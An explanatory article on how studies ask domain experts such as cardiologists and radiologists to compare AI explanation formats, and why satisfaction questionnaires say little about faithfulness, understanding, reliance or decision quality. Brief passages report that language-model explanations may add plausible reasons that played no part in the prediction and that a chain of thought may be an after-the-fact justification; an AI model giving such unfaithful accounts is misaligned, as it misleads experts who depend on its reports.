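# Asking domain experts to compare explanations of AI outputs: study design, satisfaction questionnaires and their validity

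## What these studies measure and the terms they use

Expert comparison of explanations is a method for evaluating artificial intelligence (AI) systems that explain their outputs. Developers recruit people trained in the field where the system will be used, such as physicians or engineers, and show them a description of a case (a scenario), a model's output for that case, and one or more explanations of the output. The experts then say whether they understand the explanations, whether there is enough detail, and which one they prefer. The method belongs to explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to make complex models understandable to their users.

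Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, ran a typical study of this kind. They interviewed twelve German cardiologists, an internist and two heart failure nurses about a planned warning system. Every participant read about the same patient. A model had used seven laboratory values to estimate this patient's risk of decompensation, a worsening of heart failure that often leads to hospital admission. The participants saw three explanations of the prediction in turn and, after each, answered open questions based on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale (ESS), a published questionnaire. They then ranked the three explanations, and twelve of the 15 participants put a bar chart first.

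The interviews clearly showed what these clinicians liked, but they did not test whether the chart described the model correctly or would help anyone treat a patient better.

### The explanation formats

A single hypothetical patient can illustrate the common explanation formats. The model predicts an 80% risk of decompensation for her, compared with an average prediction of 55% across all patients.

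SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides the 25-point gap among the inputs. NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, might account for +18 points, creatinine for +6, haemoglobin for +4 and sodium for −3, for a total of 25. Software usually draws the shares as bars, with one colour for inputs that raise the risk and another for those that lower it.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for the model's output to change. For example, the model would have put a patient's risk at 30% if her NT-proBNP had been 1,400 instead of 3,600. This describes how the model behaves, and doesn't imply that any treatment could lower her NT-proBNP or that she would be safer if it did.

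A language model can also write the explanation as a paragraph: "The high risk mainly reflects a strongly raised NT-proBNP, and reduced kidney function adds to it." *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) describes a system that explains its skin cancer diagnoses this way, and three dermatologists rated its reports. Fixed templates are a simpler way to produce text. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), the researchers used them to turn feature shares and counterfactuals into sentences for physicians. Unlike a template, which can only repeat what the explanation method computed, a language model may add a plausible reason that played no part in the prediction.

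Other systems show similar past cases, such as three patients with comparable lab values, two of whom decompensated. The expert has to work out what the cases have in common.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies with users. Of these, 58 used explanations that rank or weight the inputs, 14 used examples and 8 used counterfactuals. SHAP was the most common method. The search dates from May 2024, too early to include much work on explanations written by language models.

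A bar chart and a counterfactual table contain different information and also look different. If experts prefer the chart, either difference may be the cause, and ten of the participants in the heart failure interviews did praise its bars and colours.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

**Faithfulness** is how well an explanation matches what produced the model's output. If the chart attributes 18 points to NT-proBNP, changing that value should change the prediction considerably, and a developer can check this by changing the input and rerunning the model. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) treats faithfulness as a requirement wherever lives depend on the prediction.

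Experts are badly placed to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In the study by Haas and colleagues, one cardiologist approved of the SHAP chart because it ranked NT-proBNP highest, as daily practice would suggest. The cardiologist had checked whether the chart agreed with medical knowledge. If the model had picked up a spurious pattern in its data, a faithful chart would look medically odd, and a good cardiologist would probably mark it down.

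**Explanation satisfaction** is the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system or output being explained. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) gives this definition and adds that people may feel satisfied while their understanding is patchy or wrong.

**Tested understanding** requires a task that a person can fail. The researcher shows the cardiologist a new patient and asks what the model will predict, or asks which change to the inputs would bring the prediction below a threshold. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) called these tasks forward simulation and counterfactual simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. The right answer is whatever the model would output, even if the model is wrong about the patient. In the heart failure interviews, twelve participants praised how the counterfactual table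 helped them understand the prediction. Yet six people had at first read its rows as one patient's course over time rather than as separate what-if cases, and a rating scale alone would not have revealed this mistake.

**Reliance** is how far a person's decision moves with the model's advice. Researchers usually measure it by having the expert decide once alone and once more after seeing the advice. Where the answer is a choice between options, they can count how often people switch to the model's answer. Where it is a number, they can compute the weight of advice:

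weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (model's estimate − initial estimate)

Say that a cardiologist first puts the risk at 40% and the model says 80%.

- She settles on 50%: (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25.
- She settles on 80%: (80 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 1.

A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice. Participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) moved their forecasts on average 0.38 of the way towards the recommendation of a company's AI system. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's, and when the two are close, a small revision can produce a large ratio. For example, someone who starts at 79%, hears 80% and ends at 82% scores 3.

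A high weight of advice is desirable only when the advice is good. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts reliance as appropriate when people follow helpful advice and reject unhelpful advice. A study therefore has to include both kinds of advice to measure appropriate reliance. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had 28 healthcare providers, most of them nurses, estimate patients' chances of a heart attack before and after seeing a model's prediction. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one, although many participants found the explanation unsatisfying. But the researchers had picked only patients for whom the model was right, so more reliance was bound to look like an improvement, and the experiment can't show whether the explanation would also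 have made people follow wrong predictions. Their version of the formula also used absolute values, so a participant who moved away from the advice would have scored as if she had followed it.

**Decision quality** is whether the final decision is correct by a standard independent of the explanation, such as a biopsy result or the patient's later course. It can improve overall even if people sometimes rely on the AI when they shouldn't. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, the physicians changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

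When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer in 64.3% of cases. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases, but this rate varied with how they judged the model's citations. Physicians who thought that none of the citations supported the model's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who saw support in at least one citation did so in 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. Still, the gap is very large, and the average accuracy does not show it.

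Researchers have studied the five properties very unevenly. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues compiled a table that lists 23 studies measuring how well users performed the task, 11 measuring satisfaction, two measuring reliance (defined in the review as willingness to hand control to the machine) and one measuring faithfulness. They classified each measurement by what the question asked, whatever the original study had called it, which was sensible because studies use the names inconsistently.

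### What a questionnaire reaches

Of these five, a questionnaire measures only satisfaction. The ESS and the System Causability Scale (SCS), a ten-item questionnaire on the quality of explanations, both record how far people agree with statements. An expert who agrees that she knows how the tool works is reporting a belief about her own knowledge, which may be false. Self-reported usefulness, the expert's statement that an explanation helped, is also a belief that may be false. Drawing conclusions about any of the other four from such answers requires an argument or, preferably, data.

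Psychologists say a questionnaire has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A satisfaction scale that mostly measured a taste for colourful charts would lack it. Criterion validity means that the scores agree with a relevant independent measure, such as tested understanding or correct decisions.

Satisfaction can't be observed directly, so researchers measure it through questionnaire items, and each set of items needs its own validation. Naveed and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI* that an instrument's validity is limited to the setting in which it was tested and calibrated. For example, a questionnaire validated with students may not be valid for cardiologists.

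### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim introduced the standard way to classify evaluations of explanations, which is by who takes part and what the participants do.

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts the system's real users to work on the real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simplified tasks, which laypeople can often do. Choosing the better of two explanations is one example, and forward simulation is another.
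- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions.

Scenario studies with experts only just count as application-grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow domain experts in this category to do a "simpler or partial task", which shortens the experiment and makes it easier to find participants. A physician who reads a case, decides, sees the explanation and decides again is doing part of her job, but if she only says which of three explanations she prefers, her task is much closer to the simplified choice between two explanations, whatever her qualifications. Haas and colleagues wanted an application-grounded evaluation but concluded that theirs did not qualify, because their prototype was not in use and nobody performed a real task with it.

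The 2017 paper also recommended measuring how much an explanation written by a human helps someone else with the same task. None of the studies described so far includes this baseline. Without it, even when the best format scores well, it is unclear how much better an explanation could be.

### Why experts, and why so few

Experts are the intended users, and what counts as an explanation depends on what the reader already knows. The third explanation in the heart failure interviews was a rule based on two laboratory values. The internist already knew the rule, by his or her own account, though a layperson might have learned something from it. Experts also notice dangers. One cardiologist raised a concern that students would have been unlikely to raise: the counterfactual table might lead someone to give a transfusion just to increase the patient's haemoglobin, which would be the wrong step.

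Domain experts' time is expensive, and most research does not involve them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation on people of any kind. They searched titles and abstracts, so they will have missed studies that mention participants only in the main text, but even ten times as many studies would be only 7% of the total. Some of the 128 relied on two or three experts. In healthcare, where user studies are a field of their own, 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed had 16 participants or fewer.

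### An invented panel for the calculations

The worked examples from here on use invented scores from an invented panel of realistic size, in which 12 experts rate 3 explanation formats (a bar chart, a text and a counterfactual) across 6 scenarios. If every expert rates every format on every scenario, the panel produces 12 × 6 × 3 = 216 ratings. If each expert sees only one format per scenario, the same 12 people produce 72 ratings, or 24 for each format when the formats are spread evenly.

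## Choosing the cases and preparing the explanations

How researchers choose the cases and produce the explanations limits what they can conclude from the panel's ratings, as a study of blood orders before surgery shows.

### A study of blood orders before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They read short written cases, six for each way of presenting a computer system's advice. For each case, they made a decision, saw the advice and decided again. One condition showed only the system's result, another added SHAP values, and the third added a clinical interpretation to the SHAP values. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the conditions so that it did not always favour the same one.

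| Average score | Result only | Result + SHAP | Result + SHAP + clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | about 0.5 | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |
| System Usability Scale (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Trust questionnaire (8 to 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| ESS (8 to 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |

All four averages rose at each step. The extra material didn't seem to bother the clinicians, whose agreement that the system was unnecessarily complex stayed just below 2 on a five-point scale.

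Each condition contained everything in the one before it, so nobody saw the clinical interpretation without the SHAP values. The last step therefore measures what the interpretation adds for someone who already has the SHAP values, not whether clinicians prefer it to SHAP. A fourth condition, with only the result and the interpretation, would have helped a lot. If it had scored 32 on the ESS, the SHAP values would have been unnecessary, and if it had scored 22, the clinicians would have needed both. Without this condition, the last step may also reflect a preference for more material of any kind.

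The ESS score of 18.6 for the result alone is odd, because the ESS measures satisfaction with an explanation and this condition had none. Some clinicians may have strongly disagreed with every statement, for a score of 8, and others may have ticked the middle of the scale to mean "not applicable", for a score of 24. The scores did vary more in this condition than in the other two. So the 8.4-point increase from the first condition to the second mainly shows that the clinicians noticed there was now an explanation. Only the remaining 4.9 points come from comparing one explanation with another.

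The weight of advice measures how much clinicians accepted the system's recommendation, so a rise is an improvement only where the recommendation was right. The study's abstract reports acceptance but mentions neither wrong recommendations nor a check of the final orders against a correct answer. The result therefore shows that fuller explanations made clinicians follow the system more, but not whether their blood orders improved.

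Participants can agree with a model much more often than they are right. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), an experiment on predicting the outcomes of business processes, participants agreed with the model in more than three of the four cases on average. With one style of explanation, they got an average of only 2.21 of the four right.

Satisfaction and acceptance correlated in the blood-product study, but not equally in all departments. Among the surgical staff (20 people, inferred from the averages), the ESS score rose from 18.0 to 31.0 across the three conditions, while the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a change that could easily be due to chance. In the emergency department, the ESS score rose from 15.8 to 32.1 and the weight of advice from 0.43 to 0.83. These groups are small, so I wouldn't generalize about surgeons from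 them, but similar satisfaction scores can evidently accompany quite different behaviour.

### Which cases to use

Ideally, researchers list the kinds of patient the tool is meant for and draw cases from each. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, which studied explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a person's risk of cancer. They used ten low-risk and nine high-risk fictitious patients, with the dividing line at 3%, the risk at which British guidelines recommend referral for suspected cancer. Every participant saw both kinds, so no explanation could do well merely because it came with the easier decisions.

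Public collections of teaching cases are more convenient. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used 20 radiology cases from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They drew cases at random, had three radiologists rate their difficulty from 1 to 5, and dropped those that seemed too easy or too hard. The final set had eight cases at level 1, five at level 3, five at level 4 and two at level 5. Journal editors presumably choose such cases for their teaching value, so striking diseases are probably more common in the set than in routine radiology work.

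A language model may also have seen public cases during training. To check for this, Spitzer and colleagues cut off each case description partway and asked the model to continue it. The continuations bore little resemblance to the originals, which suggests the model had not memorized the text, although it could still know the answer to a case without remembering its wording.

Difficulty matters because an explanation can't improve a decision that everyone gets right without help. For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers looked for a task that both people and the AI would do well but sometimes get wrong. People in a pilot study predicted students' academic outcomes correctly in just under 70% of cases. Finding an AI with similar accuracy was harder because even simple models got more than 95% right.

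Suppose experts are right 70% of the time and the model 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 decisions, the expert is wrong and the model right in 24, and the expert is right and the model wrong in 14. Researchers can tell whether people follow the model at the right times only from these 38 decisions. If the model were 95% accurate, the expert would be right and the model wrong in only 3.5 decisions out of 100.

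### Why some outputs must be wrong

One purpose of explanations is to help experts reject bad advice, and a study can test this only if some of its cases include bad advice. For example, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) showed 19 intensive-care physicians both safe and unsafe recommendations.

In a small study, a random sample of cases can easily miss the model's errors. If a model is right 80% of the time, the chance that six randomly chosen cases contain no error is 0.8⁶, or 26%. For a model that is right 95% of the time, it is 74%. Researchers therefore need to deliberately include cases where the model is wrong. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* tested 22 physicians on 16 written cases. The AI's list of ten possible diagnoses contained the right one in eight of the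 16.

This distorts the overall average but is easy to correct. Suppose physicians decide correctly in 90% of cases when the model's output is right and in 50% when it is wrong. A study with equal numbers of both gives an average of 70%. If the model is right 90% of the time in practice, the expected average is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. The correction assumes that physicians react to errors in the same way however often they see them. But a physician who has just found errors in three of six cases will probably read the seventh explanation with more suspicion than she would at work.

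The wrong outputs should be mistakes that the real system makes. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) sampled errors from a good model instead of training a worse one, because the worse model's errors and explanations would not have been realistic for a system that anyone would accept.

A study that collects only ratings needs wrong outputs just as much. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. When the model was wrong, participants who saw an explanation answered correctly only 17.2% of the time, less often than those who saw none. Explanations also improved participants' opinion of the model's response. If the cardiologists on a panel are equally satisfied with explanations of right and wrong predictions, their satisfaction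 doesn't help identify errors, and a study with only right predictions can't reveal this.

With six scenarios, as in the invented panel, four right outputs and two wrong ones would be a reasonable split. Each format would then get 12 × 2 = 24 ratings on wrong outputs, but these would concern only two patients, so one unusual case could sway the result. If each expert sees only one format per scenario, the researchers should rotate the formats so that each one appears with every patient across the panel. Otherwise, the bar chart might get the highest ratings because it was shown with the clearest cases.

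### What written cases lose

Written cases are cheap to produce, and researchers can change one detail at a time. *Surveys in clinical research*, a 2026 guide, recommends basing the cases on real patients, because a static summary leaves out information and readers interpret it differently.

*Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* points to mounting evidence that physicians describe more thorough care for an imagined case than they actually give. The paper therefore treats written cases as a good measure of knowledge but a much weaker measure of practice.

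The cases can also make the explanations look better than they are. Rago and colleagues included only patient factors that QCancer uses to predict the cancer in question. A real patient's notes contain a lot of information that the algorithm ignores, and a physician might well object to an explanation that omits it. Spitzer and colleagues used cases that averaged 55 words and came with one or two images, whereas a radiologist at work can scroll through a whole scan and look up earlier ones. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* suggests that its shortened case reports may have affected one of its results, since the physicians could not ask questions about the patients.

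Experts also have more time in a study than at work. A physician who has set aside an hour may appreciate a 200-word explanation that she would skip on a ward round, so high satisfaction with a long text is weak evidence that anyone will read it in practice.

Asking the experts how realistic the cases are takes little effort. In *Country differences in the diagnosis and management of coronary heart disease*, doctors watched films of patients played by actors and said how typical these were of the patients in their own practice. About 91% of the doctors in the US and the UK and 81% in Germany called them very or reasonably typical. This suggests that the patients were realistic, though the doctors might still have treated them differently in person.

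### Preparing explanations for a fair comparison

The most important rule is that the model produces one output per case and every format explains that same output. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used AI answers generated in advance, at an accuracy of 70%, and showed the same ones in all conditions. A study cannot hold the output fixed in this way if the formats explain different models. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians compared a Bayesian network, a type of model whose own structure serves as the explanation, with two methods that explain an already trained model. The researchers acknowledged that this introduced some bias. A clinician who prefers the network may be judging its predictions rather than its explanation.

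Researchers can also keep the output fixed and test whether the content of the explanation matters at all. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* kept the AI's insulin dose but shuffled which patient feature went with which contribution. Experts checked that no shuffled item happened to make medical sense. Physicians then made decisions on ten cases without knowing that the explanations were faulty. A satisfaction study could use the same method, because if a format scores just as well with shuffled content, its score comes from its appearance.

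Researchers should also control the length of the explanations. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that varied the length of language models' explanations for people recruited online. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Most of these readers lacked expertise in the subject. Experts may be less influenced by length, but a study shouldn't rely on that. The simplest remedy is to give all formats the same features and a similar number of words. When a format is naturally short, as a counterfactual often is, researchers can add a padded version and test whether the padding alone raises the score.

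Explanations of equal length can still differ in how plausible experts find them. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, physicians found some types of argument more plausible than others although all contained the same number of features, which surprised the researchers. The number of features therefore can't explain the difference.

It is harder to make the formats equally polished. Participants in the interviews by Haas and colleagues wanted the SHAP chart to show the normal range of each laboratory value. Any format could include normal ranges, so if only one does, it gains an advantage unrelated to the explanation method. The developers' own format is the most likely to benefit, because they may have spent months refining it and only an afternoon on the others. It helps to have one designer finish all the formats. It also helps to label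 them A, B and C and have someone with no stake in the result run the sessions, because experts who know which format the interviewer invented may hold back criticism of it.

Unfamiliar charts need an introduction. In the study by Haas and colleagues, one cardiologist reported not knowing what a SHAP value was, and several participants initially found the axis labels and units unclear. A brief explanation cleared this up, and most then described the chart as intuitive. Ratings collected before such an introduction indicate how well the chart would work for someone seeing it without training, while ratings collected afterward indicate how well it would work for someone who has been trained. Both are useful, as long as every format gets the same amount of help. Researchers can check whether the introduction worked by including a practice case with a question that has a right answer, such as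 which value raised the risk most.

Finally, the study needs a baseline in which experts see the output without an explanation, to separate the value of the prediction from the value of explaining it. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Without the prediction-only condition, the explanation would seem to have added six percentage points, when 5.2 of those points came from the prediction. However, as the blood-product study showed, participants can't sensibly rate their satisfaction with an explanation they weren't given. To get a baseline satisfaction score, researchers need a placebic explanation,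 which contains no new information.

### Separating content from format

Rago and colleagues tried to find out whether people prefer an explanation for its content or its format. Their two kinds of content were SHAP and occlusion, a simpler method that resets one feature at a time to the value of a healthy "baseline" patient:

occlusion share of a feature = prediction for the patient − prediction with that feature reset

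Occlusion and SHAP give different results when features reinforce each other. Suppose the risk is 5% with neither of two symptoms, 10% with only symptom A, 15% with only symptom B and 40% with both. Occlusion assigns 40 − 15 = 25 points to A and 40 − 10 = 30 points to B. These add up to 55, although the risk is only 35 points above the baseline. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the symptoms could be added. A adds 5 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second, so it gets 15. B adds 10 or 30, so it gets 20. Together they account for the 35-point increase.

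This happened in the study's example, a fictitious 65-year-old woman with a predicted risk of 31.9%. The six occlusion shares displayed add up to about 108 points. Each one is correct as the effect of changing that feature alone, but a reader who takes them for portions of the 31.9% risk will be confused.

The researchers showed SHAP as a chart and occlusion as either a chart or a list of sentences. Each participant saw the SHAP chart on two cases and one of the occlusion formats on two others, and rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

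| Average self-rated understanding (public / students) | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.62 / 6.18 | not tested |
| Occlusion | 5.49 / 6.81 | 6.55 / 6.73 |

When the researchers pooled the two occlusion formats, both groups rated occlusion about half a point above SHAP. But the public rated the occlusion and SHAP charts about equally, and rated occlusion higher only when it was presented as text. With only the pooled ratings, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that the public preferred occlusion for its content.

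Rago and colleagues concluded that format often matters more than content. I think this holds for the public, but the evidence from the students is much less clear. They rated occlusion almost the same whether it was shown as a chart or as text. Its estimated advantage over the SHAP chart was 0.51 points as a chart and 0.67 points as text, though only the second was statistically significant. If anything, the students seem to have responded to the content, and they are closer to domain experts than the public is.

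The table has an empty cell because the researchers saw no way to explain SHAP in sentences that were both representative and easy to understand, and they didn't want to test a simplification that might represent SHAP unfairly. Their concern is reasonable, but it means the study can measure the effect of text only for occlusion. The two charts also differed in small ways. The note beside the SHAP chart described its percentages as "indicative importance", while the occlusion note plainly explained what each number meant. The SHAP chart used red and blue, and the occlusion chart used red and green, a poor choice for colour-blind readers.

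Participants also had to pick the correct description of the percentages from four options. The students had just rated their understanding of occlusion at nearly 7 out of 10, but the odds reported for them on occlusion correspond to about 39% correct answers. This was the only result reliably above the 25% expected from guessing.

### When the prompt changes the diagnosis too

Explanations written by language models make it hard to hold the output fixed, because a different prompt can produce a different answer. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, each generated with its own prompt. The standard output named a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The chain of thought gave step-by-step reasoning towards one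 diagnosis.

| | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Correct diagnoses by GPT-4 | 75% | 65% for its first choice, 80% for any of the five | 80% |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

Only the last of these gains was statistically significant. Radiologists with the chain of thought also did 7.2 points better than those with the standard output and 9.7 points better than those with the differential diagnosis.

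Part of this advantage may come from more accurate diagnoses rather than from the explanation. The model got 16 of the 20 diagnoses right with the chain-of-thought prompt, 15 with the standard prompt, and 13 with its first choice under the differential prompt. If radiologists solved 90% of cases when the model was right and 30% when it was wrong, each additional correct diagnosis would raise their average by (90 − 30) / 20 = 3 points. At these invented rates, better diagnoses would account for 3 of the 7.2 points over the standard output and up to 9 of the 9.7 points over the differential diagnosis. The 9-point estimate is probably too high, because the right answer was often further down the differential list, where a radiologist could still find it.

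Spitzer and colleagues ran several checks for this problem. In one, they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The radiologists' odds of a correct answer with the chain of thought were still about 1.7 times those with the standard output and 2.8 times those with the differential diagnosis. In another, they kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were correct under every prompt or incorrect under every prompt. The chain of thought had no significant effect in these cases, where accuracy was 89.6% with the standard output, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 94.0% with the chain of thought.

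The researchers attribute this to the loss of the cases in which the advice made the most difference. They may be right, since the percentages suggest that only eight of the 20 cases remained, and accuracy was so high that there was little room for improvement. But the lost cases are also the ones in which the prompts produced different diagnoses or explanations of different quality, so I would expect the same result if the presentation had contributed little. I trust this check more than the statistical adjustment, which has to compare different patients, but it is too small to be conclusive.

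They also adjusted for the length of the advice, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took. The advantage over working alone fell to 4.6 points and the advantage over the standard output to 2.5. It is hard to adjust for length here because every differential diagnosis was far longer than a typical standard output. A 60-word chain of thought would have been a better test.

According to Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) helps physicians notice when the model is wrong. Their figures for wrong advice support this only when chain of thought is compared with the differential diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's first diagnosis as their own in 80.0% of cases with the differential diagnosis, 30.4% with the chain of thought and 30.6% with the standard output, which contained almost no explanation.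 The wrong cases differed between the groups, so these comparisons are rough.

The radiologists rated the three kinds of advice as similarly helpful, so a satisfaction survey alone would probably have found no difference worth reporting.

The study's comparison makes sense for a hospital choosing between three prompts, because the hospital would get the diagnoses, the length and the explanation together. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers could choose one diagnosis per case and have the model present it in all three ways. But the chain of thought would then be a justification written after the fact, and might be less faithful to how the model reached its answer.

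### When explanations of one output contradict each other

Two explanation methods may give different reasons for the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this problem, and 84% of the data scientists interviewed for the paper had encountered it in their daily work. Some disagreements are harmless. For example, SHAP and occlusion give different numbers because they measure different things, and both can be correct.

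Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care two cases in which explanation methods disagreed. The system predicted up to eight hours ahead that a patient would deteriorate, and two explanation methods each listed three main factors. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm first, and the second didn't list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

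The clinicians were largely unconcerned by the disagreement. They said they would assess the patient themselves anyway, and three said that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Rahman and colleagues concluded that disagreement is not a major concern as long as the alerts are accurate.

But both alerts in the study were accurate by design. In practice, a nurse does not know whether an alert is accurate, and the explanation is supposed to help her judge. The interviews can't show whether contradictory reasons would make her doubt a false alarm or a true one.

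Some clinicians did choose between the methods on medical grounds. One doctor said the second method made more sense because "it fits with my ground truth". The cardiologist who approved of a SHAP chart for ranking NT-proBNP first used the same reasoning. This reasoning can't identify which method describes the model correctly.

Apparent agreement between explanations can also mislead readers. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), readers saw three explanations side by side and often stuck with the one they found most intuitive. One participant tried to rank the features using a curve that shows how the prediction changes as a single feature varies, which such curves are not designed for. A second explanation happened to give the same ranking, and the participant took this as confirmation that the curve was the right explanation to use.

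Developers should measure how much explanations disagree before showing several to a panel. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, recommend checking how much the features named by different methods overlap and whether the methods agree on the direction of each feature's effect. Two lists of three factors with one in common have an overlap of a third. Explanations with low overlap may still be clinically consistent, since breathing rate and oxygen flow, for example, can point to the same breathing problem.

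If the disagreement is large, an expert who sees all the formats on one patient will partly be rating the contradiction. Showing each expert the formats on different patients, as Rago and colleagues did, avoids this as long as the patients rotate across the formats.

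## Rating, ranking and choosing between formats

Researchers can collect experts' comparisons of explanations in four ways. The table shows what each would produce if one cardiologist on the invented panel judged a single scenario.

| Method | What she does | Data she produces | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rating | Sees one format and scores it from 1 to 5 | Chart 4 | Whether her 4 means the same as a colleague's 4 |
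| Side-by-side rating | Sees all three formats and scores each | Text 5, chart 4, counterfactual 3 | How she would have scored each format without the others in view |
| Ranking | Puts the three in order | Text, chart, counterfactual | How far apart they are, and whether any of them is good |
| Paired choice | Picks the better format in each pair | Text over chart, text over counterfactual, chart over counterfactual | The same as a ranking, and also any wish for both formats or neither |

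Choosing between two formats is easy, but the number of pairs grows quickly as formats are added. Three formats make 3 pairs, and six make 15. With three formats and six scenarios, each expert makes 18 choices.

### Ratings compared with choices

Some experts score more generously than others. Suppose one expert gives the text 4 and the chart 5, while a stricter colleague gives them 2 and 3. Both rate the chart one point higher. If the generous expert had rated only the text and the strict one only the chart, the text would have scored higher, 4 to 3. When every expert rates every format, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the scores each expert gave to the different formats.

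Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, collected both ratings and choices for the same explanations, which were short texts based on SHAP values. The texts explained two models, one predicting whether customers would leave their phone company and the other whether a person smoked. For each model, one set of texts used the five most informative features. The other favoured informative features that people had rated as easy to understand, such as age and weight instead of creatinine.

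The participants were members of the public, not domain experts. Fifty-nine rated the texts one at a time on a ten-item questionnaire. Another 60 saw two texts about the same prediction and chose the one they understood better.

| | Leaving the phone company | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the easier texts in ratings (scale from 10 to 50) | 1.03 points | 0.08 points |
| Choices in favour of the easier texts | 185 of 300 | 200 of 300 |

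The choices clearly favoured the easier texts, but neither difference in ratings was statistically significant. Rossberg and colleagues suggest that the rating group may have been too small. For the smoking texts, though, the study measured a tiny difference fairly precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from a disadvantage of 0.8 points to an advantage of 1.0. A small difference can still produce a two-to-one majority if most people notice it and cannot answer that the texts are equally good. The groups also answered different questions, since the questionnaire asked about interest and the model's accuracy as well as understanding.

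Some people consistently gave higher ratings than others, and these differences accounted for 55% of the remaining variation in the phone company ratings and 80% in the smoking ratings.

### What rankings and forced choices hide

In the heart failure interviews by Haas and colleagues, the SHAP chart had an average rank of 1.26, the counterfactual table 2.20 and the two-value rule 2.53. Ten of the 15 participants put the rule last. But when the interviewers had asked about each explanation separately, 11 participants had said something positive about the rule's usefulness, compared with ten for each of the other two. These counts do not measure how strongly people felt, but they show that most participants saw some use in the rule even though it ranked last. The ranking alone could not show this, because it would have looked the same if the participants had found all three explanations useless.

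Eight participants wanted to combine formats, ideally all three, but at least the chart and the counterfactuals. One cardiologist suggested showing the chart by default and letting users open the counterfactuals with a click. A developer who saw only the ranking might have dropped the counterfactuals.

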